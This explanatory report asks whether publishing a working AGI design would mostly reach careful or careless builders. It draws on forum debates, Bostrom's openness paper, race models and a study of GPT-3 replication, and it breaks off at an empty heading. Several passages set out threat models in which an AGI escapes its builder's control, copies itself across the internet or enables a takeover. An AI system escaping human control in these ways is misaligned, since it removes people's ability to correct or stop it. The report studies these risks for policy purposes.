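# Would a published AGI design reach careful or careless developers?

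## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody has yet published a working method for building one. A researcher who believes they have found such a method could publish it, show it to a few people, or keep it secret. Publishing it would let strangers check the work, find its mistakes and improve on it, as in other sciences. It would also make the method available to anyone with the means to use it, and some of them might build the system before they knew how to make it safe. How much good or harm publication does therefore depends heavily on whether the people able and willing to build the system would do so carefully.

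Some people have faced this decision, or at least believed they did. In October 2021 a contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of AI, wrote that they might have an architecture for AGI that could be built with existing technology in three to five years. They asked whether posting about such architectures was itself hazardous, and leaned towards discussing the idea in secret with people who work on AI safety. One commenter had already decided not to share their own ideas, because doing so would speed up AGI if the ideas were right and probably change nothing if they were wrong. Another replied that somebody else had probably had the same thought already, and that nearly everyone who had it would do nothing, but that one person acting on it could be enough. A third argued that anyone who couldn't build the system themselves was too far from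 the top of the field to be right, and so could publish safely.

The argument against publishing an AGI design rests on an unstated assumption that faster progress is a loss no matter which readers make it. Publishing might be a gain if mostly cautious people took up the design and less cautious rivals were going to build an AGI anyway. The third commenter's rule is even weaker, because building an AGI may take money and hardware as well as insight, and a person can have the insight without the other two.

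In *Shall we bite the apple?*, a programmer with 34 years of experience put the same dilemma to the forum as a hypothetical. The programmer had tested the components of a self-improving program separately and had only to rewrite them in a faster language, join them and start the program. Governments and companies had not answered. If the method was wrong, publishing it was an easy way to find out, since somebody would show the error. If it was right, publishing looked dangerous, because some readers would be programmers who did not care about the risk and would rebuild it out of curiosity. These readers would not wish anyone harm. Most commenters thought the design very likely did not work and said the programmer should talk to safety researchers before running anything.

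A design shown to only a few people can still easily leak. Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), has its staff mark every internal project as secret, private or public. Selected individuals may know about a secret project, and selected groups about a private one. This is partly because a secret is less likely to hold as more people learn it. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* people all keep it with probability *p*ⁿ. For thirty people, Conjecture gives 74 percent when *p* is 99 percent, 21 percent when it is 95, and 4 percent when it is 90. These figures are rough, since colleagues are not independent of one another, but by the same formula even a group of five at 95 percent would leak nearly a quarter of the time. This report therefore uses *disclosure* for any act that makes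 a design known outside the group that found it, from a private briefing to full publication.

Secrecy also has dangers, which depend on who keeps the secret. A lone researcher who says nothing leaves the design unused, while a large company may be building from it in secret. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* considers the second case, in which a company's leaders might hide the existence of AGI for months while using it to develop still more powerful systems.

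### Design, code and weights

A *design* is the set of ideas, algorithms and know-how from which someone can build a system. *Code* is a program that expresses those ideas in a form a computer can run. Systems that learn from data also have *weights*, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that hold what the system has learned. *Open weights* are weights released for anyone to download, run and retrain.

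Each of these saves the recipient a different amount of work. Someone with the weights needs hardware to run the system and can skip the training, which is usually the expensive part. Someone with only the training code must still find the data and pay for the computing power. Someone with only the design must write the code as well, and then get it to work, which can be the hardest step. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, pointed out that researchers often struggle to reproduce a neural network's results from the published paper. The results can hinge on hyperparameters, the settings a researcher picks before training begins, and on differences between computers. She therefore thought papers and data less dangerous to share than code. Releasing all the code needed to run an AGI, on the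 other hand, seemed to her extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could start it and it might then copy itself across the internet. (For a system that learns, "all the code needed to run" it would have to include the weights.)

Her point about papers applies less to a design in the full sense, which includes know-how. A discloser who also wrote down which settings worked and which failed would spare the recipient much of the struggle.

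Disclosing a design also leaves more of the safety work to the recipient than releasing weights does. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing its weights, and that training stays in place unless a recipient deliberately removes it. Someone who discloses a design can only recommend tests and limits, which the recipient may ignore, so it matters more whether the recipient is careful.

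### The forms of openness

Openness can cover more than technical material such as papers, code and weights. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists openness about science (algorithms, models and insights), source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals, plans and how an organisation governs itself. A laboratory can be open about some of these and closed about others, and each is a matter of degree. Bostrom notes that even the most open laboratories of the time did not broadcast their research conversations through always-on webcams and microphones. When he uses "openness" without qualification, he means the prompt public release of source code and the free publication of algorithms and ideas.

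He judges each form of openness differently. Openness about safety techniques is clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much of the other kinds of information. Openness about goals is generally welcome, because developers who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may also intensify a race. He worries most about openness in science and code, where his answer depends on timing. Anything a project releases while advanced AI is far off will have spread widely by the final stage anyway, so a project might begin open and close later. But a project that is free to close later cannot offer its openness as a binding promise to share.

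An AGI design falls under science in this scheme, and whoever holds a workable one has reached the late stage, where Bostrom sees the greatest drawbacks to openness. They could still use the other forms of openness, for example by announcing that a design exists without describing it, or by explaining how to control such a system without explaining how to build it. Krakovna suggested a similar division within the code. A developer could publish the objective function, which defines what the system is trying to achieve, and withhold the optimisation code that achieves it. Outsiders could then judge the goal without getting the means to achieve it. It is uncertain how cleanly anyone could separate these kinds of information in practice, since instructions for controlling a particular system may reveal a good deal about how it works.

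### Careful, careless and malicious developers

Most people who read a disclosed design would do nothing with it. A *replicator* is a person or group that would build a working system from it. A *careful developer* is a replicator that would delay, limit or abandon the system until it had good grounds to think it safe. A *careless developer* is one that would go ahead without such grounds, whether or not it meant harm. A *malicious developer* wants the system in order to do harm. It counts as careless however thoroughly it tests, because its tests check that the system will do damage on command. It is named separately here because the danger it poses arises in a different way.

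Bostrom divides the long-term problem of AI into two parts. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The *political problem* is how to reach a situation in which the people and institutions that AI empowers use it for the common good.

Suppose first that an AGI can escape its builder's control. The builder's intentions then matter little, because the system does not carry them out. A well-meaning team and a terrorist group that both skipped the safety work would end up with much the same uncontrolled machine. Careless developers are the main concern in this case, because well-meaning people in a hurry presumably far outnumber people who want a catastrophe.

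If an AGI reliably does as its builder tells it, a careless developer who means well will still have accidents, but can notice them and tell the system to stop. Disaster then comes mainly from a malicious developer who orders it. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) records the view that a moderately advanced AGI in the hands of a person with immoral ends may be more dangerous than a highly advanced one going wrong by itself. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had a related fear in *Open Source AI*, that AI would let a small group take dictatorial control over everyone else, though such a group need not think of itself as malicious.

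A developer's care matters most when control is possible but takes work, because the same design then yields a safe system in some hands and an uncontrolled one in others. Care would hardly matter if control took no effort, and if control were impossible, a careful developer could only abandon the project.

Popular treatments often blur the difference between an AGI that its developers fail to control and one that is dangerous because it obeys malicious users. For *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* (2018), Futurism asked five experts to consider a hypothetical in which a scientist has worked out how to build an AGI, but the system "is evil or could only be used for malicious purposes". This wording combines the two dangers. The hypothetical also leaves out a design that a careful developer could use safely and a careless one could not, which is the case where the mix of recipients matters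 most.

### Who has asked the question

Hibbard made an early case for an open design in a paper he wrote no earlier than 2007. He thought openness would discourage corruption among the people in charge of AI, let many people search the design for errors, and encourage political cooperation. He also conceded that "malicious and incompetent people" might use an open design to build harmful AIs, and answered that benign and competent people would have to out-compete them. His pairing of malice and incompetence is close to the distinction between malice and carelessness.

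In 2012, while working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, Goertzel and Pitt compared closed and open approaches to developing AGI. In the closed approach, a hand-picked group would work in a top-secret installation. The open approach would follow the model of Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read and change. Goertzel and Pitt preferred the open approach, partly for sociological reasons, but called this preference an intuition and said that nobody could weigh the considerations rigorously.

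The founding of OpenAI brought the question to a much larger audience. OpenAI dates its public announcement to December 2015, and Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of the founders, as saying that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Critics, including the blogger Scott Alexander in his essay *Should AI Be Open?*, objected that this would also help careless builders. Inside the organisation, the commitment to openness was already qualified. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote in an email that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open", and that it was acceptable not to share the science so long as everyone benefited from the result. Musk answered "Yup". Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) dates Sutskever's email to 2016. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange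 after Musk sued the company, to show that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI.

Bostrom's paper was circulating by August 2016, when Krakovna cited it, and appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work directly on the subject, although Goertzel and Pitt had discussed it in a section of a peer-reviewed article five years before. His main worry was that openness would make the race to build advanced AI closer, so that a team that paused for safety might lose its lead to "some other less careful developer".

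Nearly all of these writers were considering the ongoing policy of a project or a whole field, which can start open and change as the danger grows. The two people who wrote to LessWrong were each considering whether to publish a single design, which can't be withdrawn once it is published.

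## From disclosure to outcome and the number that matters

A published design harms nobody until somebody builds from it. Its consequences depend on who learns of it, which of them could build the system, who would choose to, how carefully they would work, and how their success or failure would affect everyone else.

Suppose 1,000 groups learn of a design. Fifty have the money, hardware and skill to build the system, and twenty of those decide to do it. These twenty are the replicators. The other 980 may criticise the design or lobby a government about it, but they build nothing, so their caution or recklessness makes no direct difference.

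The share of careful groups may rise at one step and fall at the next. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 groups would be careful if they built. Ability might go along with care, so that 25 of the 50 able groups are careful. But careful groups may also be more inclined to decide against building. If a fifth of the able careful groups and three fifths of the able careless ones go ahead, the replicators are 5 careful groups and 15 careless ones. Careful groups then make up 10 percent of readers, 50 percent of those able to build, and 25 percent of those who do. So even if the best-equipped laboratories are also the most safety-minded, most replicators might not be careful.

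### Intention, effort and success

A group that intends to build safely may skimp on the effort, or put in real effort and still fail. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two teams that understand how hard it is to align a powerful system but are still tempted to move resources out of safety work to beat each other. It lists unrecognised misalignment as a separate risk, in which a system has the wrong goals and its developers haven't noticed.

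*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If twenty honest groups each judge when it is safe to start, the most optimistic group starts first, and its judgement may be the furthest off.

Developers may also become less careful under pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended mainly on their position in the race, rather than on the level of risk or their own taste for risk, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. A game can't reproduce the stakes of AGI, but if developers behave at all similarly, a group that sincerely promises caution before a disclosure may abandon it if the disclosure helps rivals get ahead.

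If nobody yet knows how to make an AGI safe, a careful developer can't build a safe one and helps mainly by waiting. Waiting is useful if people learn more about safety in the meantime. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories whose safety knowledge grows with time. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. Without such learning, slowing down only prolongs the world's exposure to the systems already running, and nobody in the model has a reason to do it. A careful group that hasn't yet switched anything on adds no exposure of its own by waiting, but its waiting doesn't stop a careless group from going ahead.

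### The careful share

The *careful share* is the fraction of replicators that are careful developers. It can be very different from the fraction of careful groups among all the groups a disclosure reaches. The difference depends on the *selection correlation*, which is the correlation across all those groups between being a replicator and being careful. A group that will never build the design counts as careful if it would be careful were it to build it.

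Let p_S be the fraction of groups that are careful, p_R the fraction that would replicate, and p_RS the fraction that are both. The usual correlation between two yes-or-no characteristics, written φ (phi), is

φ = (p_RS − p_R × p_S) / √(p_R(1 − p_R) × p_S(1 − p_S))

The top line compares the overlap between the two characteristics with the overlap that chance alone would produce. The bottom line scales the result so that it lies between −1 and 1. The careful share is p_RS divided by p_R, so solving for p_RS and dividing by p_R gives

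careful share = p_S + φ × √(p_S(1 − p_S)(1 − p_R)/p_R)

When φ is zero, replicators are as careful as everyone else. In the invented example, p_S is 10 percent and p_R is 2 percent, so the square root is 2.1 and the careful share of replicators is 0.1 + 2.1φ.

| Selection correlation φ | Careful share | Careful replicators | Careless replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 31% | about 6 | about 14 |
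| 0.2 | 52% | about 10 | about 10 |
| 0.3 | 73% | about 15 | about 5 |
| 0.4 | 94% | about 19 | about 1 |

A correlation of 0.2 raises the careful share of builders from 10 percent to 52 percent, although it would count as weak in most subjects. The effect is this large because only one group in fifty builds, so even a slight tendency for careful groups to be among the builders changes the mix a great deal.

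The correlation in this example can't exceed about 0.43. It reaches that value when all twenty replicators are careful, and it can't go higher because the other eighty careful groups still build nothing. Its lowest possible value is about −0.05, when no replicator is careful. Judging whether a correlation of 0.3 is low therefore requires knowing the highest value it could have reached.

φ also depends on whom one counts. Suppose the news reaches 100,000 groups instead of 1,000, a tenth of them careful, and the same twenty build. The careful share is still 52 percent, but φ falls from 0.2 to about 0.02, because the disclosure has reached 99,000 more groups that do nothing. For predicting what happens, the careful share is the better number, and φ is a way of reasoning about how selection produces it.

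The share of replicators that are careful does not show how many careless ones there are. At φ = 0.2, care and building go together and most replicators are careful, but about ten careless groups would still be building AGI. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the actions of twenty groups combine into one outcome for the world.

### Three rules for the outcome

The first group to finish may determine the outcome, because its system could give it a lead that nobody can close. If all replicators are equally fast, the chance that a careful one finishes first equals the share of replicators that are careful. But care usually takes time. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that needs six months of work after the rest of the system is running. If 52 percent of replicators are careful, but each is half as likely as a careless one to finish first, the chance of a careful winner is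 35 percent.

Several formal models of AI races use some version of the first-to-finish rule. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each firm has a capability, which is how fast it could develop the technology without precautions. The firm with the highest score wins, and a firm can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the chance of disaster rises with the number of times the winning team or teams skipped safety steps, so the losers' omissions don't affect it. In that model, others may also discover that a team was unsafe and refuse its product, which gives even a selfish developer some reason to take care.

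Under this rule, a careful group with a long lead is valuable, and publishing the design gives up that lead. Bostrom suggests that such a front-runner could accept a slower but safer system for a while and use the time to arrange enough global coordination to prevent the launch of more dangerous ones.

In a *weakest-link outcome*, a single careless replicator is enough to cause the disaster. The obvious case would be an AGI that escapes control and can't be stopped. The number of replicators then matters as well as how careful they are on average. If there are *n* replicators, and each is careful with probability *q* independently of the others, the chance that at least one is careless is 1 − *q*ⁿ. If each is 90 percent likely to be careful, that chance is 41 percent with five replicators and 88 percent with twenty. For even odds that all twenty are careful, each would have to be nearly 97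 percent likely to be careful.

These figures depend heavily on the groups being independent. Groups that read the same research and follow the same regulations might be careful or careless together, and if all twenty always behaved alike, the chance of any carelessness would be 10 percent instead of 88. The chance of disaster also differs from the chance of carelessness, because a careless group may avoid disaster and a careful one may cause it. Suppose a careless group has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careful group a 1 percent chance. With twenty independent groups, each 90 percent likely to be careful, the total chance of disaster is about 32 percent. Nearly half of that comes from the careful groups, whose small risks add up because there are so many of them.

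Bostrom expects a large enough pool of competitors to include at least one that would proceed without adequate safeguards. Gan's model raises a similar worry even though its laboratories are identical. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake, and each competes for a commercial prize that favours arriving early. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes into account only part of the danger it creates. The model gives a 53 percent chance of catastrophe with two laboratories, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and used it as an input, so none of these figures is an estimate of the real danger. In this version, the number of laboratories doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace, and the risk rises only because they race harder.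 In a second version, each extra laboratory adds its own hazard. The laboratories may then slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case Gan computed.

The same model contains an argument for openness. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately and completely, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race. Each laboratory's research would also move everyone forward, and each would have to count all the danger it added. Gan finds that they would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, taking 69 months over a stage that three racing laboratories finish in 18, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan calls this an ideal case, since real releases come with a delay, laboratories keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Publishing an AGI design once is even further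 from the ideal, because everyone would start from the same point but each group could then work in secret to pull ahead.

If many groups had AGIs of similar strength, the careful groups' well-controlled systems might detect and block a system that had gone wrong. Even a modest share of careful groups could then be enough to restrain the careless ones, provided that the careful groups also held most of the power. Counting groups doesn't show whether they would, because one careless group could own more computing hardware than ten careful ones.

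Bostrom calls this line of thought quite problematic. Having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will act on people's behalf or stay under human control. If they are copies or close variants of one template, they may all have the same flaw. Openness makes this more likely, since groups that can use the same algorithms have less reason to invent their own. This is especially true of replicators, who by definition work from one design. He also points out that systems can interact in ways nobody expected, and that attack may be easier than defence at some level of technology. If it is, a world with many independent powers is in danger even if most of them are peaceful.

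The three rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same set of developers. The table shows the chance of a good outcome with twenty independent, equally fast and equally powerful replicators, assuming careful ones always succeed and careless ones always fail.

| Chance that each replicator is careful | First to finish decides | One careless group is enough | A careful majority contains the rest |
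|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 52% | 52% | almost 0 | 48% |
| 90% | 90% | 12% | almost 100% |

A careful share of 90 percent can reassure someone who expects containment but should alarm someone who expects a weakest-link outcome, even if they agree completely about who the replicators are. They disagree about the technology, in particular whether one uncontrolled AGI could do irreversible damage before anyone could respond. The rules can also apply in sequence. A careful group might finish first but be unable to stop the others, which would leave the weakest-link problem.

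### A ratio model for publishing research

People who publish ordinary AI research face a milder version of the same problem, since a paper about safety can also help somebody build more capable systems. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a LessWrong post of April 2023, tries to break that decision into parts. ("Prosaic" alignment works on systems built with existing methods, and an s-risk is a risk of suffering on a vast scale.) It starts from three quantities that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, proposed for the field as a whole:

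- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a fraction of all AI researchers. Christiano's guess was 1 or 10 percent, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- B is how much those researchers speed up capabilities by accident, compared with what they would do if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 percent.
- C is how much worse it is to bring capabilities forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month. He guessed 10.

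Multiplying A by B gives the accidental speed-up, between 0.1 and 1 percent of a month of capability progress for each month the safety field works. Multiplying that by C gives the harm, between 1 and 10 percent of the value of the safety work. If these guesses are right, safety researchers as a whole do far more good than harm.

The post then adapts this to a single publication, using three ratios. The first is the number of researchers who would apply the work to alignment divided by the number who would apply it to capabilities. The second is the capability progress from the alignment use divided by the capability progress from the capabilities use. The third is the good done by the resulting alignment progress divided by the harm done by the resulting capability progress. A publisher wants the first and third to be high and the second to be low, so the three can't just be multiplied together,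 and they are more useful as a list of considerations than as a formula.

The author admits that hard numbers for these ratios are "essentially impossible to conjure", and that people rarely have honest intuitions about their own important ideas. The author advises that if the case for publishing depends on one of these unknowable factors turning out well, sharing the work openly may not be safe, and the researcher should choose carefully whom to show it to.

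The author later added a note to the post endorsing it less strongly, having come to agree with a criticism by Neel Nanda, another alignment researcher. The author had also concluded that a newcomer to the field couldn't judge such dangers correctly. In the discussion below the post, a critic said that newcomers tend to wildly overestimate the harm their work could do, and that the fear paralyses them. The critic added that almost any comment on the internet has irreversible consequences, so an argument against publishing has to show that the expected harm is large. This is a fair reply for a first research project. It is less helpful for a workable AGI design, which could do enormous harm, although it's a good reason to doubt that a newcomer has one.

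The first ratio resembles the careful share, but it sorts readers by what they use the work for. This makes sense for a partial result, which one reader can use to study safety and another to improve a product. But a safety researcher who builds from a complete design has built an AGI, like any other replicator, so what matters is how careful that researcher is. The ratios also treat harm as proportional to the number of people causing it, which doesn't fit a weakest-link outcome, where one careless reader can outweigh any number of careful ones.

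### What would have happened anyway

None of this yet measures how much difference a disclosure makes. Its *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, when somebody else might still have rediscovered, leaked or stolen the design.

Researchers have argued over this in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its output. Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards aligning AI, but it also made language models more useful and so may have hastened AI progress in general. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work partly by arguing that it was increasingly "overdetermined" that somebody would do it. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths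 of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic in the comments thought the effect was far larger. The critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and argued that ChatGPT's release led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic also argued that the work was not bound to happen, since the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up the same kind of training was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano replied that the public had underrated language models, and that ChatGPT corrected a misperception that would have been corrected soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

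A discovery still has a counterfactual effect if someone else would have made it later. According to a reply in the same thread, doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. If a rival would have found a design two years later, disclosing it now gives the world up to two fewer years to prepare.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post written partly against Christiano's argument, goes further and argues that progress compounds, so a small step made slightly early can bring catastrophe much closer. It adds that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the accelerations would add up. A commenter pointed out a mistake in the first claim. Suppose capability grows exponentially, and a discovery gives the field what it would otherwise have achieved in the next month. Every later milestone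 then arrives one month early, and compounding doesn't increase that gap. The same is true of any growth whose speed depends only on the level already reached, because the discovery just moves the field one month further along the same path.

It stops being true if the discovery changes the path, for instance by attracting money and people who would otherwise have stayed away, as Christiano's critic believed ChatGPT had done. A convincing AGI design would surely attract plenty of both. The post's other claim, that many small accelerations add up, doesn't depend on compounding.

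For an AGI design, the counterfactual also includes who ends up using it. Suppose that without disclosure there's a 60 percent chance that some careless group will rediscover or steal the design and build from it. If disclosure raises this to 88 percent, it adds 28 percentage points of risk under the weakest-link rule. Disclosure is also responsible for any disaster it brings forward, but the other 60 points would be there even if the design were kept secret.

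The answer can reverse depending on who would have built the system without publication. Suppose one careless company is close to finding the design by itself and has no serious rival. If the first to finish decides the outcome, publishing to twenty equally fast groups with a careful share of 52 percent raises the chance of a careful winner from almost nothing to about half. If one careless group is enough to cause a disaster, the company would have caused it anyway, and publication only makes it happen sooner.

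## Who would be able to build from a disclosed design

To build from a published design, a group needs enough computing power, money, data and the practical know-how that papers leave out. A group that has one of these tends to have the others, since money buys chips, data and experienced staff. This means more groups can build than if the four were unrelated. Suppose that, for each of the four, one group in ten has enough. If the four were unrelated, only one group in 10,000 would have them all, and among a thousand groups that read the design, probably none could build from it. If the same groups always had all four, a hundred of the thousand could.

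### Designs limited by ideas and designs limited by hardware

Who could build AGI from a published design depends mainly on how much computing power the design needs. The missing piece might turn out to be an idea that would have worked on ordinary computers years ago, in which case almost anyone who can program could build AGI once the design was published. But if the design needs months of training on many thousands of specialised chips, as it might, only large companies and states could use it.

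Bostrom argues that if hardware is the bottleneck, openness gives more influence to those who already have wealth and power. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and perhaps their data. Computing power is spread fairly widely around the world, money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. A secret breakthrough could happen anywhere, and a single company or a few people are more likely to make one than to acquire most of the world's computers.

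The opposite can happen if existing computers are already powerful enough and the field lacks only one last insight. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Key ideas arrive at a rate *r* per researcher per year, and an AI needs *k* of them. A lone researcher who works for *y* years has a probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding any given idea, and *p*ᵏ of finding them all. A group of *n* researchers working for the same time has a probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) of finding any given idea, and *q*ᵏ of finding them all. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, and its advantage grows with the number of missing ideas.

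Suppose a lone researcher has roughly a 10 percent chance of finding any given idea (*ry* = 0.1). A team of ten has a 63 percent chance. If five ideas are missing, the team is about 13,000 times as likely as the individual to find them all. If four of the five are already public, the team is only 6.6 times as likely to find the last one, which is less than its tenfold advantage in numbers. One of a hundred people working separately would find it before the team about ten times in eleven.

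A complete design leaves no ideas to find, so larger teams lose even their modest advantage in finding them. Groups then differ only in their hardware, money, data and know-how.

Early critics of OpenAI worried about AI that was limited by ideas rather than computing power. One of them, Scott Alexander, revised his position in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He explains that he and others objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because they did not yet know how much AI would depend on computing power, training and scale. They assumed it would consist of algorithms "that could simply leak", so anyone with an open model could be their own leading laboratory. Instead, he writes, people can use an open model but not improve upon it. That is slightly too strong, since he also points out that anyone can retrain one to hack, but pushing a model past the best existing systems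 does take a large company's hardware. His revision applies to the kind of AI that exists now, and an AGI design that ran on ordinary computers would justify his original fear.

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, describes how that might look. Very many people become able to build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thinks this particularly likely under four conditions:

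- A safe AGI is considerably harder to build than an unsafe one.
- Software holds back progress more than computing power does.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and an unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing methods than a safe one.
- Organisations can't keep software secret for long.

Publishing a design would make the last condition unnecessary, because the design would no longer be secret. In a related scenario, somebody builds a safe AGI first, but it can't protect the world from the unsafe ones that soon follow.

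Bergal was extrapolating from the machine learning of 2020, when small teams stayed close behind large organisations and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She wasn't sure that the scenario deserved separate attention. The growing importance of hardware since then makes it less likely, at least for AI of the current kind. If it did happen, anyone who wanted an AGI could make one while careful groups waited for a safety method that nobody had yet invented, so being able to build one would be no evidence of care.

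### How developers reproduced GPT-3

GPT-3 is one example of what happens when a developer publishes a design whose use is limited by hardware. OpenAI described the language model in May 2020, publishing its architecture and training settings but keeping the weights private. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier traced what other developers did next, using case studies of nine models, including GPT-3.

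The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 took 23 months. Meta published it in May 2022 as OPT-175B, which scored about 2 percent below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, had also tried without success. DeepMind had a better model within seven months but waited another year to publish the paper. Cottier was 85 percent confident that every publicly known model of this kind developed in the first two years after GPT-3 involved a machine-learning company with more than $10 million. Some of these companies worked with universities or state bodies, but no university, state laboratory or independent group built one alone.

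| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Computing power was the main obstacle for developers, followed by expertise. Data and ideas held them back much less, because data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas were public. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers, someone else would have made the same discoveries in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

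Money could make up for a lack of skill. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware to reproduce GPT-3 with $2 million for computing. With $10 million, a developer could pay for more failures and less efficient training, and would need only about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large models.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, staff and data. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models would improve as they got larger. News of GPT-3's abilities sped up its imitators more than any other help they could have done without, including donated computing power and free software tools. Similarly, announcing that an AGI design works, even without describing it, could prompt the strongest groups to start building their own.

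The estimates are rough, and many ranges span a factor of ten. Cottier also warns that he generalised from a few cases in one narrow field. Still, the estimates show that a published method may be of little help to most readers when hardware is expensive. By contrast, once Meta and others released trained weights, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run such a model themselves.

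### Computing power and money

The final training runs of recent models differ greatly in size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. It also gives estimates, which it labels speculative, of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, both from 2025.

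These figures imply rough dollar costs if a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would then take about four million chip-hours and cost $8 million. One the size of GPT-5's would cost about $90 million, and one the size of Grok 4's about $700 million. In Cottier's estimates, trials and failures brought the total to roughly four times the cost of the final run. On that basis, a Kimi-sized project would need about $30 million for computing, which many companies, practically any state and some rich individuals could afford. A Grok-sized project would need nearly $3 billion, which far fewer groups could afford. Nobody knows where in this range the cost of building from an AGI design would fall, or whether it would fall outside it.

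The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about a quarter of GPT-4's training computation. Some of this gain may come from training on the output of stronger models, which the developer of the first AGI of its kind could not do. Chips have improved too. According to Cottier, the chips Meta used for OPT-175B could be up to six times as efficient as those used for GPT-3.

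A published design stays published, so the number of groups able to use it would grow as costs fell. If the cost halved every year, a billion-dollar project would cost about $31 million after five years. Costs may not keep falling, because a few rich buyers could take most of the best chips or governments could restrict their sale. But someone who publishes because only three careful companies can afford to build the design is relying on a fact that may soon change.

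Having hardware or money is not, in itself, strongly linked to being careful. A very large data centre is hard to hide, so a government could inspect it, and a company that owns one has a lot to lose from a disaster. But the same company may be competing hard against others with equally large data centres. Investors could insist on safety work or press for a quick return. A group with no money can also find a sponsor, as some developers of models like GPT-3 did.

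### Data

Data was a small expense for a GPT-3-like model. Cottier estimated that producing GPT-3's raw training text cost about $660,000, and a typical project to build such a model spent about 31 times as much on computing. A lack of ready-made datasets and code for preparing them delayed EleutherAI's smaller model by about four weeks.

Published machine-learning research seldom depends on data that outsiders can't get. For *RECLAIM*, a test of AI agents, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had an AI system classify 687 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Only about 5 percent relied on material that was unpublished, behind a paywall or available only on request.

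An AGI design might require data that is scarcer than text, such as recordings of factory work, laboratory measurements or logs of how people use computers. A company that already held such records would have an advantage that publishing the design could not remove. Bostrom found the role of data harder to assess than that of hardware, because it depends on which kind of data matters at the time. Any link between data and care may favor careless developers, since a group that ignores privacy and copyright has more material to train on than one that respects them.

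### Know-how

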